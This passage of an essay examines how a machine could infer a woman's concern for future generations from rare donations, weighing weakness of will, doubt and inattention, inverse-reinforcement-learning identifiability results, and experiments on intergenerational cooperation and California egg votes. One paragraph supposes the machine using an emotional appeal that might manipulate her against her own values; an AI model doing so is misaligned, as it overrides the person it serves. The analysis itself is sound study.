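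Richard Holton proposed a different account of weakness of will, one that doesn't depend on the person's judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines it as unreasonably abandoning a resolution, which is an intention formed to resist inclinations the person expects to feel later. Suppose someone resolves on Monday to run on Tuesday because she knows she'll feel lazy. She is weak-willed if she then stays at home because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she broke her leg. Holton and May, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, later concluded from experiments that the ordinary notion is looser, and that several factors affect whether people apply it.

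On Holton's account, an observer can also look for traces of resolutions, such as a promise to a friend or a standing order that the woman later cancels. But a resolution can disappear along with the judgement behind it. Alison McIntyre points out that some people who give in also persuade themselves that giving in was best. If the woman does this, she may tell the machine that gifts to the future probably don't work, and the machine will record her excuse as a doubt.

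### A factor for weakness

To turn the view into a likelihood, we can multiply the pull of the value at the moment of action by a factor k, which is below 1:

$$P(\text{give}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(5 - k\,wx)}$$

Here wx is how much she judges a gift to be worth, and k·wx is how strongly it motivates her. If k = 1, she acts on her values as the original model assumes, and if k = 0, her values don't affect what she does.

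The factor k takes the place of her credence p in the formula, so the arithmetic is the same. The high-stakes hypothesis, on which a gift is worth 50 units, fits her record if k is 0.8%. The machine has no more reason to imitate her weakness of will than to imitate her doubts.

How much this helps the hypothesis depends on the machine's prior for k. Suppose every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If a gift is worth 50 units, only a narrow range of k makes ten gifts likely, so the hypothesis does worse than the best fit by a factor of about 70. If a gift is worth 50 million units, the range is a million times narrower and the factor is about 70 million. The hypothesis loses credibility in proportion to the value it assigns to a gift, so the value multiplied by the credibility stays at about 0.7 units. If the machine began with even odds between such a hypothesis and one in which a gift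 is worth 0.4 units to a woman of firm will, it would value a gift at about 1.1 units on average. This is well below the cost of 5, however high a value the first hypothesis assigns.

That protection disappears if her will could fail completely. Suppose the machine gives a 10% prior probability to k being exactly zero. If k is zero, all her gifts were noise, which makes her record about half as likely as the best fit does. The hypothesis is therefore discounted by a factor of about 20, however much a gift is worth, and stakes of around 100 units are enough to make the machine give. Watson's limit has a practical use here. If a value that never inclines her to act isn't one of her values, the machine should give no weight to k = 0, and very little to any k so small that she would never feel any pull.

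### Why plans and actions come apart

Psychologists often explain weakness of will by how people discount delayed rewards. Under a constant discount rate, waiting an extra day reduces a reward's value by the same fraction whether the reward is due tomorrow or in a month. Hyperbolic discounting instead multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + αt), the same curve that noisy forecasts can produce. This curve falls fast at first and then flattens, so an extra day's wait reduces the value much more when the reward is near than when it is distant.

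*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates this with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. With α at 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. This preference reversal can't happen under a constant discount rate, because the extra day would always reduce the value of the $110 by the same fraction.

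The curve fits choices about the distant future less well than choices about money. For a gift worth 50 units whose benefits arrive in 1,000 years, an α of 12% a year would match the woman's record. But postponing the payment by a year would only lower its cost from 5 units to about 4.5, so she would also refuse to pledge next year's gift. She would prefer giving to keeping the money only if the payment were about a century away. She would therefore be steadily impatient rather than weak-willed, because she would never make the good plan that a weak-willed person breaks.

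Economists often use a simpler model that multiplies everything that isn't immediate by the same fraction, which is the factor k again. When she has to pay now, k shrinks the benefit but not the cost. When she can promise to pay next month, k shrinks both, so the ranking follows her values. With a gift worth 50 units and k at 0.8%, the formula predicts that she gives 1% of the time when asked for cash and signs a binding pledge 59% of the time. Field experiments on delayed gifts can test this kind of prediction.

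But a k of 0.8% is extreme. Someone who applied that factor to her own money would rather have a dollar today than $120 next month, whereas preferring $100 today to $110 tomorrow requires only a k below 91%. Either the woman is far weaker-willed about future generations than people are about money, or weakness explains only part of her record. If k were 50% and she also thought a gift had a one in ten chance of working, her ten gifts would be consistent with valuing a successful gift at about 8 units, or 20 times what the record suggests at first sight. That combination seems believable, but the resulting value is still far below one thousands of times larger than anything else in her life.

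### Inferring temptation from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues built a model that jointly infers a person's preferences, her beliefs and how she discounts future rewards. Each hypothesis specifies how much she likes each restaurant, which ones she thinks are open, how steeply she discounts and how noisy her choices are. It also specifies whether she is naive, and expects to want later what she wants now, or sophisticated, and predicts that she will change her mind. The model updates the probability of each hypothesis based on the route she takes.

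In their main example, Alice is looking for lunch. She can choose between a vegetarian café and two identical donut shops, one slightly closer to her starting point. She walks past the turning for the closer donut shop and takes the shortest route to the café, but goes into the other donut shop on the way.

In the model, each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a moment later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. The table uses made-up figures to show how this produces Alice's route when the value of a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t.

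| | Donut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Utility on arrival | 10 | 4 |
| Utility one step later | −4 | 12 |
| Value from the start (8 and 11 steps away) | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Value from near the donut shop (1 and 4 steps away) | 3.7 | 2.8 |

At first the café looks better to her, so she sets off for it, but close to the donut shop her ranking reverses. Her route rules out two simpler explanations. If she had preferred donuts all along, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if she had liked the café much more, she would have walked on. Under the model, the remaining explanations are that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and likes the café somewhat more than donuts.

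Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut shop. If a noodle shop on that route is closed and she may not have known, she could instead have been heading there and settled for the café. The model weighs both explanations by how well they fit her behaviour.

Evans and colleagues then compared the model with human judges. They showed 120 people the two routes, after earlier walks that suggested the walker preferred the café. These judges gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without the earlier walks and wrote their own explanations. This group mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the explanations in a broadly similar way. People seem to explain behaviour by weakness of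 will mainly when they already have some reason to think the person wanted something else.

In the last experiment, a walker ate at the donut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 human judges, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but an even split is within the margin of error. Even a clear majority would show only that the model's inferences match people's, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human guesses.

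Alice's route was informative because she set out for one place and ended up at another. A refusal on its own shows no such change of course, so it is like walking straight to the nearer donut shop. The machine would learn more from a donation form the woman left half completed, or from signs that she avoids the street where a charity collects.

### Whose standard makes a choice weak

An observer who calls a refusal weak needs some standard other than the woman's choice for judging what her best option was. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, argues that traditional revealed preference theory can't provide one, because it assumes that people do what is best for them. When someone's preferences reverse over time, an economist has to decide which of them should count, and that means judging how the person ought to live. Ostapiuk cites Robert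 Sugden among the economists who resist such judgements because the judgements call people's autonomy into question. The danger in this case is that an observer who thinks everyone should care about future generations will see every refusal as weakness.

Ostapiuk takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a film of *Moby Dick*, Captain Ahab has lost his leg, and a blacksmith comes to seal the wound with a hot iron. Ahab begs him not to, but the crew hold him down, and afterwards he seems glad to be alive. Schelling noted that the grateful Ahab is no longer in pain, and concluded that he didn't know whether the hour of agony was worth it.

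Ostapiuk proposes following people's intentions over their momentary desires, on the grounds that intentions show what they really want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly support giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation. These standards are better than the observer's own because they come from the person, but following them can still lead to the wrong choice. Huckleberry Finn decides that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. A machine that followed Huck's considered judgement would have turned Jim in. Nomy Arpaly and other philosophers argue that someone like Huck can act more sensibly than he judges, because his judgement leaves out things he cares about.

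The best evidence of weak will is probably what people do to control themselves. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the sirens, and smokers ask their friends not to give them cigarettes. People do these things knowing that they will later want the opposite, and because these are choices too, even a strict economist has to count them. If the woman had set up a donation that was hard to cancel, the machine could classify her later attempts to cancel it as weak without assuming any view about the future. An observer could also check himself by reversing the values. If a man said that charity begins at home but kept slipping money to strangers, and the observer wouldn't call those gifts lapses, then he is probably judging the woman by his own values.

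### A lifetime without regret

Weak-willed people usually show some sign of conflict, such as feeling regret, making resolutions or trying again. If the woman refused 990 times and was never bothered by it, it seems more natural to call her indifferent than weak-willed.

Whether a person regrets refusing can count as evidence in the same way as the refusals. Suppose a weak-willed person regrets one refusal in a hundred and an indifferent person regrets none. The chance that a weak-willed person regrets none of 990 refusals is then about 1 in 21,000, so an absence of regret would lower the odds of weakness relative to indifference by that factor. This figure assumes that each refusal is a separate occasion for regret, and it depends heavily on the rate. If a weak-willed person regrets only one refusal in a thousand, the chance is 37% and the absence of regret is very weak evidence.

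A low rate is to be expected, because people get used to their failings, and someone who persuades herself each time that refusing was best has nothing to regret. *Weakness of Will*, a 2013 Ohio State University thesis, adds that a person can be weak without ever making a resolution, if she judges the act best, believes she would follow through and unreasonably fails to resolve on it. These replies allow for weakness without the signs that would distinguish it from indifference. The more of them a defender needs, the more the case that the woman cares depends on what she says. A single period of real conflict, such as a year in which she pledged, lapsed and was ashamed of it, would support the view more than any of these replies.

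### Whether values are weights at all

The views described so far all treat the woman's concern for the future as a weight, but differ on its size. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption because utility functions leave out the reasons why one option ranks above another. People choose by applying richer concepts, such as health, honesty or beauty, and often form a preference on the spot from whichever of these apply. An observer who doesn't know someone's reasons is unlikely to predict her preferences in new situations in ways she would endorse.

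One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. The person evaluates her options separately under each concept she uses to judge them, tries to combine the results into one ranking, and then acts on it. The second stage can fail, for example when she has to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, and yet not think them equally good.

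If the woman can't rank helping future people against her own comforts, her 990 refusals don't necessarily show that she gives those people little weight or that her will is weak. Keeping the money takes no decision, and she may have done it repeatedly without judging it better. The machine's estimate of 0.4 units would then describe only how she happened to respond when asked for twenty dollars. It would make little sense to multiply that estimate by a million to guess what she would want in a far larger decision.

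The machine still has to decide what to do when her ranking doesn't compare the future with her other concerns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want such models to make hard choices explicit instead of hiding them in a number, which is good advice when the machine can ask her. When it can't, it has to act on some comparison that her ranking doesn't contain.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025), another critic of utility functions, argues that a machine can learn a person's values from her other values as well as from her behaviour. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never seen the man near one. The cousin presumably values his health, and a scorpion would threaten it. Similarly, if Miriam gets a flu vaccine, we should infer that she wants to avoid the flu. A program that recorded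 only a high utility for being vaccinated would miss this.

Such inferences follow a simple calculation. If Miriam would lose 100 units of value by catching the flu, and the vaccine lowers her risk from 30% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth 20 units to her, plus anything it is worth in itself. De Font-Reaulx thinks this works even for unprecedented catastrophes, because they would destroy so much else that people value. So the machine could infer that the woman would want to prevent human extinction, whatever she did with her twenty dollars.

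The argument is strong for disasters that threaten her, her family or the institutions she loves, but weaker for people in the year 14,000, whose welfare doesn't serve her other values. If she cares about them for their own sake, that is one of her basic values, and de Font-Reaulx gives no way to derive basic values from others. His method also assigns each value a number. He cites neuroscience to support a single mental currency of value, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences have gaps. If he is right, the machine still needs a weight for future people, and a low estimate from her gifts could still result from weakness of will. If they are right, she may have no weight on some questions, so modelling her will better wouldn't always recover one.

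## Whether choices alone can tell these explanations apart

Even if the woman does give weight to future people, her ten gifts in 1,000 chances fit at least four accounts of how large that weight is. In each row below, a gift costs her 5 units and β is 1.

| Account | Worth of a gift that works | Why she rarely gives | Predicted rate of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight | 0.4 | A gift is worth less to her than it costs | 1% |
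| Doubt | 50 | She thinks it has a 0.8% chance of working | 1% |
| Inattention | 50 | She considers future people on one occasion in 300 | 1% |
| Weak will | 50 | Her concern moves her with 0.8% of its proper force | 1% |

Doubt and weak will match low weight because 0.8% of 50 is 0.4. Inattention produces the same rate in a different way. On one occasion in 300 she thinks of future people and practically always gives. On the others their welfare plays no part in her choice, but softmax noise still leads her to give 0.67% of the time, as it would someone who didn't care. Together these make 1%. (If she never gave by accident, she would have to consider future people one time in 100.)

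The accounts all fit everything she has done, but their estimates of what a gift is worth to her differ by a factor of 125. Suppose a machine knew that a gift would work and could make it for her at a cost of 5 units. It should keep her money if the low-weight account is right and give if any of the others is right.

### Why more refusals don't help

With doubt and weak will both included, the formula is

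$$P(\text{give}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(5 - k\,p\,wx)}$$

where p is her credence that a gift would work and k is the share of its proper pull that her concern has on her. The weight w affects her choices only through its product with p and k. After 1,000 choices, the machine can say that the whole product is about 0.4, give or take 0.3. After a million choices at the same rate, it could say 0.40, give or take 0.01. But a weight 125 times larger and a credence 125 times smaller give the same product, so the extra data leave the weight as uncertain as before. Inattention isn't part of the product, but it causes the same difficulty, because a single rate of giving can't determine both how often she considers a gift and what she thinks it is worth.

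The machine's prior therefore determines which explanation it favours. If it starts with 70% on low weight and 10% on each of the other accounts, it will still have those probabilities after a million choices. A gift that it knows will work is then worth about 15 units on average, so the machine gives. The priors should reflect how unusual such extreme doubt or weakness would be, but if they are wrong, no number of refusals can correct them.

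### Changing one thing at a time

The accounts make different predictions when her situation changes. The next table shows how often she would give, or sign a pledge to give, after each change.

| Account | Proof that the gift works | A prompt to consider it | A binding choice in advance | A gift with twice the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Doubt | Nearly 100% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
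| Inattention | 1% | Nearly 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Weak will | 1% | 1% | 59% | 1.5% |

Proof raises p to 1, and a prompt makes her consider future people every time. The weak-willed woman still signs a binding pledge 59% of the time, because her weakness shrinks the pledge's cost as well as its benefit. Doubling the effect raises the product from 0.4 to 0.8 on three of the accounts, but makes no difference if she is inattentive, because she already gives whenever she thinks of it.

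A rise from 1% to 1.5% is hard to detect. The machine would need to observe about 3,000 more chances to give before the odds between the two rates typically reached 20 to 1. If a gift had ten times the effect, the rate would rise to 27% on the other three accounts but stay at 1% under inattention, and about five offers would be enough. But a lack of response wouldn't prove inattention, because someone who gives a fixed share of her budget, or whose concern levels off as the numbers grow, might not respond either.

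If her will is this weak, softmax makes her choices about the future almost random, because what she would give up and the benefit have both shrunk to nearly nothing. A weak-willed woman who cared nothing for future people would still sign the pledge 49% of the time, and it would take about 150 offers to distinguish her from one who signs 59% of the time. A rise in pledging is therefore much clearer evidence of weak will than of concern for the future.

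The table also assumes that each change affects only one thing, but an appeal that presents evidence also reminds her that future people exist. An experimenter could separate the two effects by sending some people only the reminder, and could use the same method to check whether an offer to pledge works mainly as a prompt.

Several of these explanations may apply to her at once. Suppose she thinks a gift has a 10% chance of working and her concern has 8% of its proper pull, so that a gift worth 50 units moves her with a force of 0.4. Proof that the gift would work would alone raise her rate of giving to 27%. From that rate the machine could calculate that k·wx is 4, and therefore that she had put the chance at 10%. If she then signed a binding pledge 97% of the time, the log odds of signing, k·wx − 5k, would be 3.6. The proof and the pledge therefore supply the two equations that her original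 record lacked, and solving them gives a k of 8% and a gift worth 50 units.

The last step is very sensitive to error. If she chose slightly more carefully when pledging, with β at 1.1, she would sign 98% of the time. A machine that still assumed β was 1 would estimate k at 0.8% and the value of a gift at 500 units. A change of less than one percentage point in her behaviour would raise its estimate of her concern tenfold.

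### Values and decision procedures that fit any behaviour

These predictions also depend on knowing what each intervention does, for example that evidence changes her beliefs but not her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could conclude about someone's values without any such assumptions. They use "planner" to mean the process that turns values into behaviour, including all of a person's rationality and biases. Their observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation and tries to split this behaviour into a planner and a set of values. Such an observer would know how the woman responds to every prompt, pledge and piece of evidence, so no further experiment could help.

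Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every set of values fits every pattern of behaviour. We can choose any values we like and pair them with a planner that ignores values and produces the behaviour we observed. The proof is trivial, but the result is a serious problem for a machine designed to play safe. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the machine does, under some set of values it loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst possible mistake. Observing a person's behaviour can't rule that set out, because every set of values fits what the person does.

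Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the values. They then construct three absurd explanations that do very well by this measure:

- The person values nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
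- At each moment she values doing exactly what she does, and she always takes the option she values most.
- At each moment she hates doing exactly what she does, and she always takes the option she hates most.

Running an explanation's planner on its values generates the person's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Each absurd explanation consists of that program and a few short instructions, so it is close to the minimum length.

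A sensible-sounding explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length. If we reverse the woman's values and make her planner treat every value as its opposite, her behaviour stays the same. Under this explanation, she wishes future people harm, and her planner turns that wish into occasional gifts to them. A machine that inferred these values from her behaviour might spend her money on making future people worse off.

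These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

### What the result leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. One of their reasons is that a sensible explanation has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as sensible. American and Indian observers have given systematically different explanations of the same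 behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to derive values from behaviour and haven't found one.

These arguments are much weaker than the proofs. Human behaviour is extremely complicated, so a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to produce it. A similar argument would cast doubt on physics. We could account for the history of the universe with a law that lists every event, but most scientists expect the real laws to be simpler than such a list.

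If the sensible explanation were the shortest, its mirror image would matter less. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit, so if the reversal took ten digits, the mirror image would be about a thousand times less likely. The machine could then practically ignore it, because the stakes under the two explanations would be equal and opposite. But nobody knows how to find the shortest program for a person's behaviour, so we can't check whether it is the sensible one.

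People constantly judge each other's values and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned all of these from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them would let a machine infer the rest from behaviour. Their result shows that an observer has to bring some assumptions to the experiments in the table to infer anything about values from them. The experiments can still be useful, and the result doesn't favour any of the four accounts.

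We can learn more by looking at how a person makes a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence. Her values in these two cases are opposite. If we could see her reasoning, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. For a computer program we could read the code, although we would still have to know what its variables stood for. Doing the same with a brain is much harder.

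We could also watch what Alice did when she knew Bob's cards, but this test assumes that seeing the cards changes her beliefs and not what she wants. We need the same assumption when we give the woman proof that a gift works. The assumption is reasonable, and most people would make it without noticing.

It is less safe when the machine itself tries to persuade her. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a person who behaves differently after manipulative advertising. The new behaviour is consistent both with the person still acting rationally on their own values and with the advertiser having overridden those values. Similarly, if an emotional appeal from the machine raised the woman's giving from 1% to nearly 100%, the machine might have removed an obstacle to a value she already held or manipulated her into acting against her values.

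### When the observer knows how she decides

Knowing how someone makes decisions isn't always enough to recover her values from her behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people whose time discount rate isn't constant, including those who follow the hyperbolic curve that psychologists use to explain weakness of will. They find that, in general, even an observer with unlimited data and the correct model of how a person's values produce her behaviour can't learn enough about those values to identify the best course of action for her. Most of their results assume that each task ends within a limited number of steps.

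They illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a gym membership. Buying the membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits are worth 30. The person divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. Before she buys, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she doesn't exercise.

A second person could make the same choices with different values. Suppose she enjoys buying a membership, which is worth 1 unit to her, while exercise brings her no benefit and is worth −1 unit. She also buys a membership and then goes home. If the first person doesn't foresee her change of mind, the difference in value between the options at each step is the same for both people, so softmax noise wouldn't distinguish them either. But a machine that got them both to exercise would probably leave the first person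 better off and the second worse off.

Binding pledges raise the same problem. If the woman signs, she may care about future people and be weak-willed, or she may enjoy making pledges. An experimenter could offer her a pledge she knew would achieve nothing. If she signed it just as readily, her other pledges would be weak evidence that she cares about future people.

### Assumptions for recovering values and beliefs together

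Economists often try to recover a person's values, beliefs and patience from her choices over time. In an August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust count the unknowns to explain why choices alone can't determine all three. Suppose someone faces ten situations, each with two options. Her choices provide ten independent probabilities, and so ten equations, but explaining them involves 211 unknowns: her discount factor, ten rewards (with one option in each situation as a baseline) and 200 numbers for her beliefs about where each option leads.

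The most common way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Researchers can then estimate beliefs by observing what happens after each choice. This works for a traveller who has learned how long each route takes, but not for gifts to people thousands of years from now, because nobody has observed how those gifts turn out. The assumption would also rule out mistaken doubt, one of the explanations we want to test.

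If researchers know the discount factor and the beliefs, they can recover the other rewards by assuming a value for the reward of one option in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly but still estimate the rewards wrongly and fail when conditions change. The machine's estimate for the woman relied on the assumption that refusing saves her only 5 units. If filling in the donation form also causes her 1 unit of annoyance, her record implies that a gift is worth 1.4 units to her, more than three times the original estimate.

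Researchers can also work in the other direction, inferring beliefs from known rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025), who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. Tennis players clearly want to win, but we can't assume a figure for how much the woman wants to help future people, because that is what we are trying to find out.

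Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved, according to Rawat and Rust, that an observer can determine someone's rewards up to a constant by watching her in two environments, if her actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that an observer can identify both the rewards and the discount factors of experts by watching experts with different planning horizons. These results support the strategy of changing the woman's situation, but the observer still needs a correct model of how she responds to each environment.

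Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new conditions hold under every explanation that fits the data. In the woman's case, the low-weight, doubt and weak-will explanations all predict that she will give 1.5% of the time if the effect of a gift doubles. A charity could use that prediction to forecast its income, but a machine acting on her behalf would need to know more, because the explanations have opposite implications for whether it should make the gift.

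Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on distinguishing mistakes caused by an inability to optimise from those caused by irrational beliefs. That distinction is very close to the one between weak will and doubt. They report successes when a model's assumptions are approximately right. For instance, Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour. Such a test can expose a bad model, but it may not single out one explanation, because several models could pass it.

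### People who are still learning

The woman may not yet know what she wants or which gifts would achieve it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues, May 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn from experience, and considers two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner is someone whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer of such a learner can find out which option is best but can't in general find out how much better it is. For example, if someone takes the same option every time, all her options may be equally good, or the one she takes may be the only one worth anything. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so no method of inference can be accurate in both.

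If we assumed that the woman was a no-regret learner, we would have to reject the high-stakes hypothesis, because on that hypothesis she loses 45 units each time she refuses and never improves. But we would learn very little about smaller weights. Keeping the money is best for her whenever a gift is worth less than 5 units, so the machine couldn't distinguish a gift worth nothing to her from one worth 4.9 units. For a decision with a million times the effect, those two values would differ by 4.9 million units.

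The other learner chooses by softmax, using her current estimate of what each option is worth. For her, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the full set of rewards from how often she takes each option. The proof has several conditions:

- The observer knows β.
- She has taken every option at least once.
- Her estimates approach the truth, so that her total error grows more slowly than the number of choices.
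- The observer fixes the sum of the rewards in advance, since choices reveal only differences.

The guaranteed accuracy is also worse for rare choices. The error bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest option, so it is about fifty times larger for someone who gives 1% of the time than for someone who gives half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that a similar guarantee holds for predicting the learner's choice probabilities.

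For the woman's record, their method gives a utility gap of −4.6 between giving and keeping, which again makes a gift worth 0.4 units. Whether this is her real valuation depends on whether her estimates approach the truth. The model's learner sees the reward of each option she takes and can correct her mistakes, but the woman gets no such feedback. If she wrongly began with a 0.8% credence that her gifts work, she could keep that belief for life, and the machine would become increasingly confident that a successful gift was worth only 0.4 units to her.

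## What people do when acting is prompted, shared or binding

If doubt, inattention or weak will explains the woman's refusals, she should act differently once someone removes that obstacle. Nobody has tested this with gifts to people in the year 4000, but experimenters have let groups use up money that later groups needed, asked donors to pay in two months instead of today, and given people a way to avoid being asked to donate. California's voters have also twice restricted the production of the kind of eggs that most shoppers in the state were buying.

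### Leaving something for the next group

Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), designed a game in which five people shared a pool of 100 units of money and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow. Players gained nothing by holding back, since no later group could repay them.

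When each player decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools collapsed. If each player holds back with a probability of 68%, all five do so only 15% of the time. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only 4 still had a full pool, and none did by the fourth group. An observer who saw only the empty pools might have concluded that people cared nothing for later groups, even though most players had held back.

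In another 20 games, the players voted on how much everyone should take, and the median vote bound the whole group. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended, partly because three restrained players can outvote two greedy ones. If restrained players always ask for 10 units and make up 68% of all players, the median vote alone saves the pool about 81% of the time. Voting also led more people to choose restraint, raising their share to 88%, which is enough to save the pool about 99% of the time.

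Voting lost most of its benefit when it bound only three of the five players and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84% of pools survived fifteen groups under full voting, compared with 1.5% under partial voting. FORRT's replication database entry, *Cooperating with the future*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, from 2018, and records it as successful.

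Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, ran a similar game online with 415 people and a limit of 40 units. The share of groups that left the pool intact was 17% without voting and 88% with it. In a second version, the players knew only that the limit was somewhere between 30 and 50. To separate the arithmetic of voting from the change in behaviour, Balmford and colleagues took the choices people made in games without voting and simulated the result of counting them as votes. The table shows how often the simulated groups saved the pool.

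| How the group decided | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each player took what she chose | 19% | 8% |
| The same choices, counted as votes | 33% | 56% |
| Real votes | 90% | 78% |

When players knew the limit, most of the improvement came from them asking for less once the result would bind everyone, but when they didn't know it, most came from outvoting those who wanted a lot.

A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog about the original experiment leaves open whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or gave confidence to those who already did. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Balmford and colleagues asked players to predict what the rest of their group would do, and those who expected restraint tended to show it. But selfish people may expect others to be selfish too, so the predictions could result from the players' values rather than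 cause their choices.

A January 2026 preprint removed the other group members altogether. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, recruited visitors to public science events in Montpellier. Some decided alone how much of a 60-unit pool to take, and others decided in threes, with up to 20 units each. The pool refilled if the total was 30 or less. Taking half the maximum cost a player €4.50 in either version. Of the 137 people who decided alone, 97.8% left enough for the next player. Of the 123 who decided in threes, only 69.9% kept to their share. (Bayle and colleagues give a total of 371 participants, which these two groups don't add up to.)

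Bayle and colleagues conclude that people do care about those who come later but hold back less when they expect others to take too much. They also mention a less flattering explanation, that people in groups of three could tell themselves the others would save the pool. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers didn't ask players what they expected. If the first is right, the woman would give if she knew that others were giving, but if the second is right, she would give only when she had nobody else to leave it to.

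Either way, the experiment supports the idea that the presence of other people can hide a concern for the future, but it doesn't show that the concern is large. If everyone restrains themselves until the last player empties the pool, the first player's €4.50 sacrifice brings the next four players €22.50 between them. That is worthwhile for anyone who values a euro for one of those players more than 20 cents for herself.

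### Votes for hens and purchases of eggs

In 2008, 63% of California's voters supported a ban on small cages for egg-laying hens. At the time, 90–95% of the eggs Californians bought came from hens in such cages, according to the economist Jayson Lusk, in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate that cage-free eggs cost a dollar a dozen more, or 56%, in supermarkets across the country.

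The 2008 vote is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure didn't prohibit the sale of caged eggs from other states. A voter could support it and still expect to buy cheap eggs. The legislature passed a law in 2010 to prohibit those sales. Voters faced a clearer choice in 2018, since Proposition 12 banned the sale of eggs from caged hens wherever the hens lived. It passed with 61% of the vote.

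*Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) compares the 2018 vote with supermarket egg sales in 18,837 voting precincts. In the average precinct, 62% voted for the ban, but only 15% of the eggs sold that year were cage-free. Cage-free eggs cost an average of $1.37 more per dozen.

They explain the gap without assuming that anyone is weak-willed or confused. Suppose a shopper would pay λ dollars to stop the production of one dozen caged eggs, whoever eats them. If she buys cage-free eggs herself, she prevents one dozen, so she does it only if λ is more than $1.37. If N other people buy caged eggs, a ban prevents N + 1 dozen and still costs her only $1.37. She therefore votes for it if

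$$\lambda > \frac{1.37}{N + 1}$$

If a ban on caged eggs would also bind a million other buyers, a shopper has reason to vote for it even if she values the switch to cage-free at only a ten-thousandth of a cent per dozen. Almost everyone who cares at all should therefore vote for the ban, including most of those who buy caged eggs.

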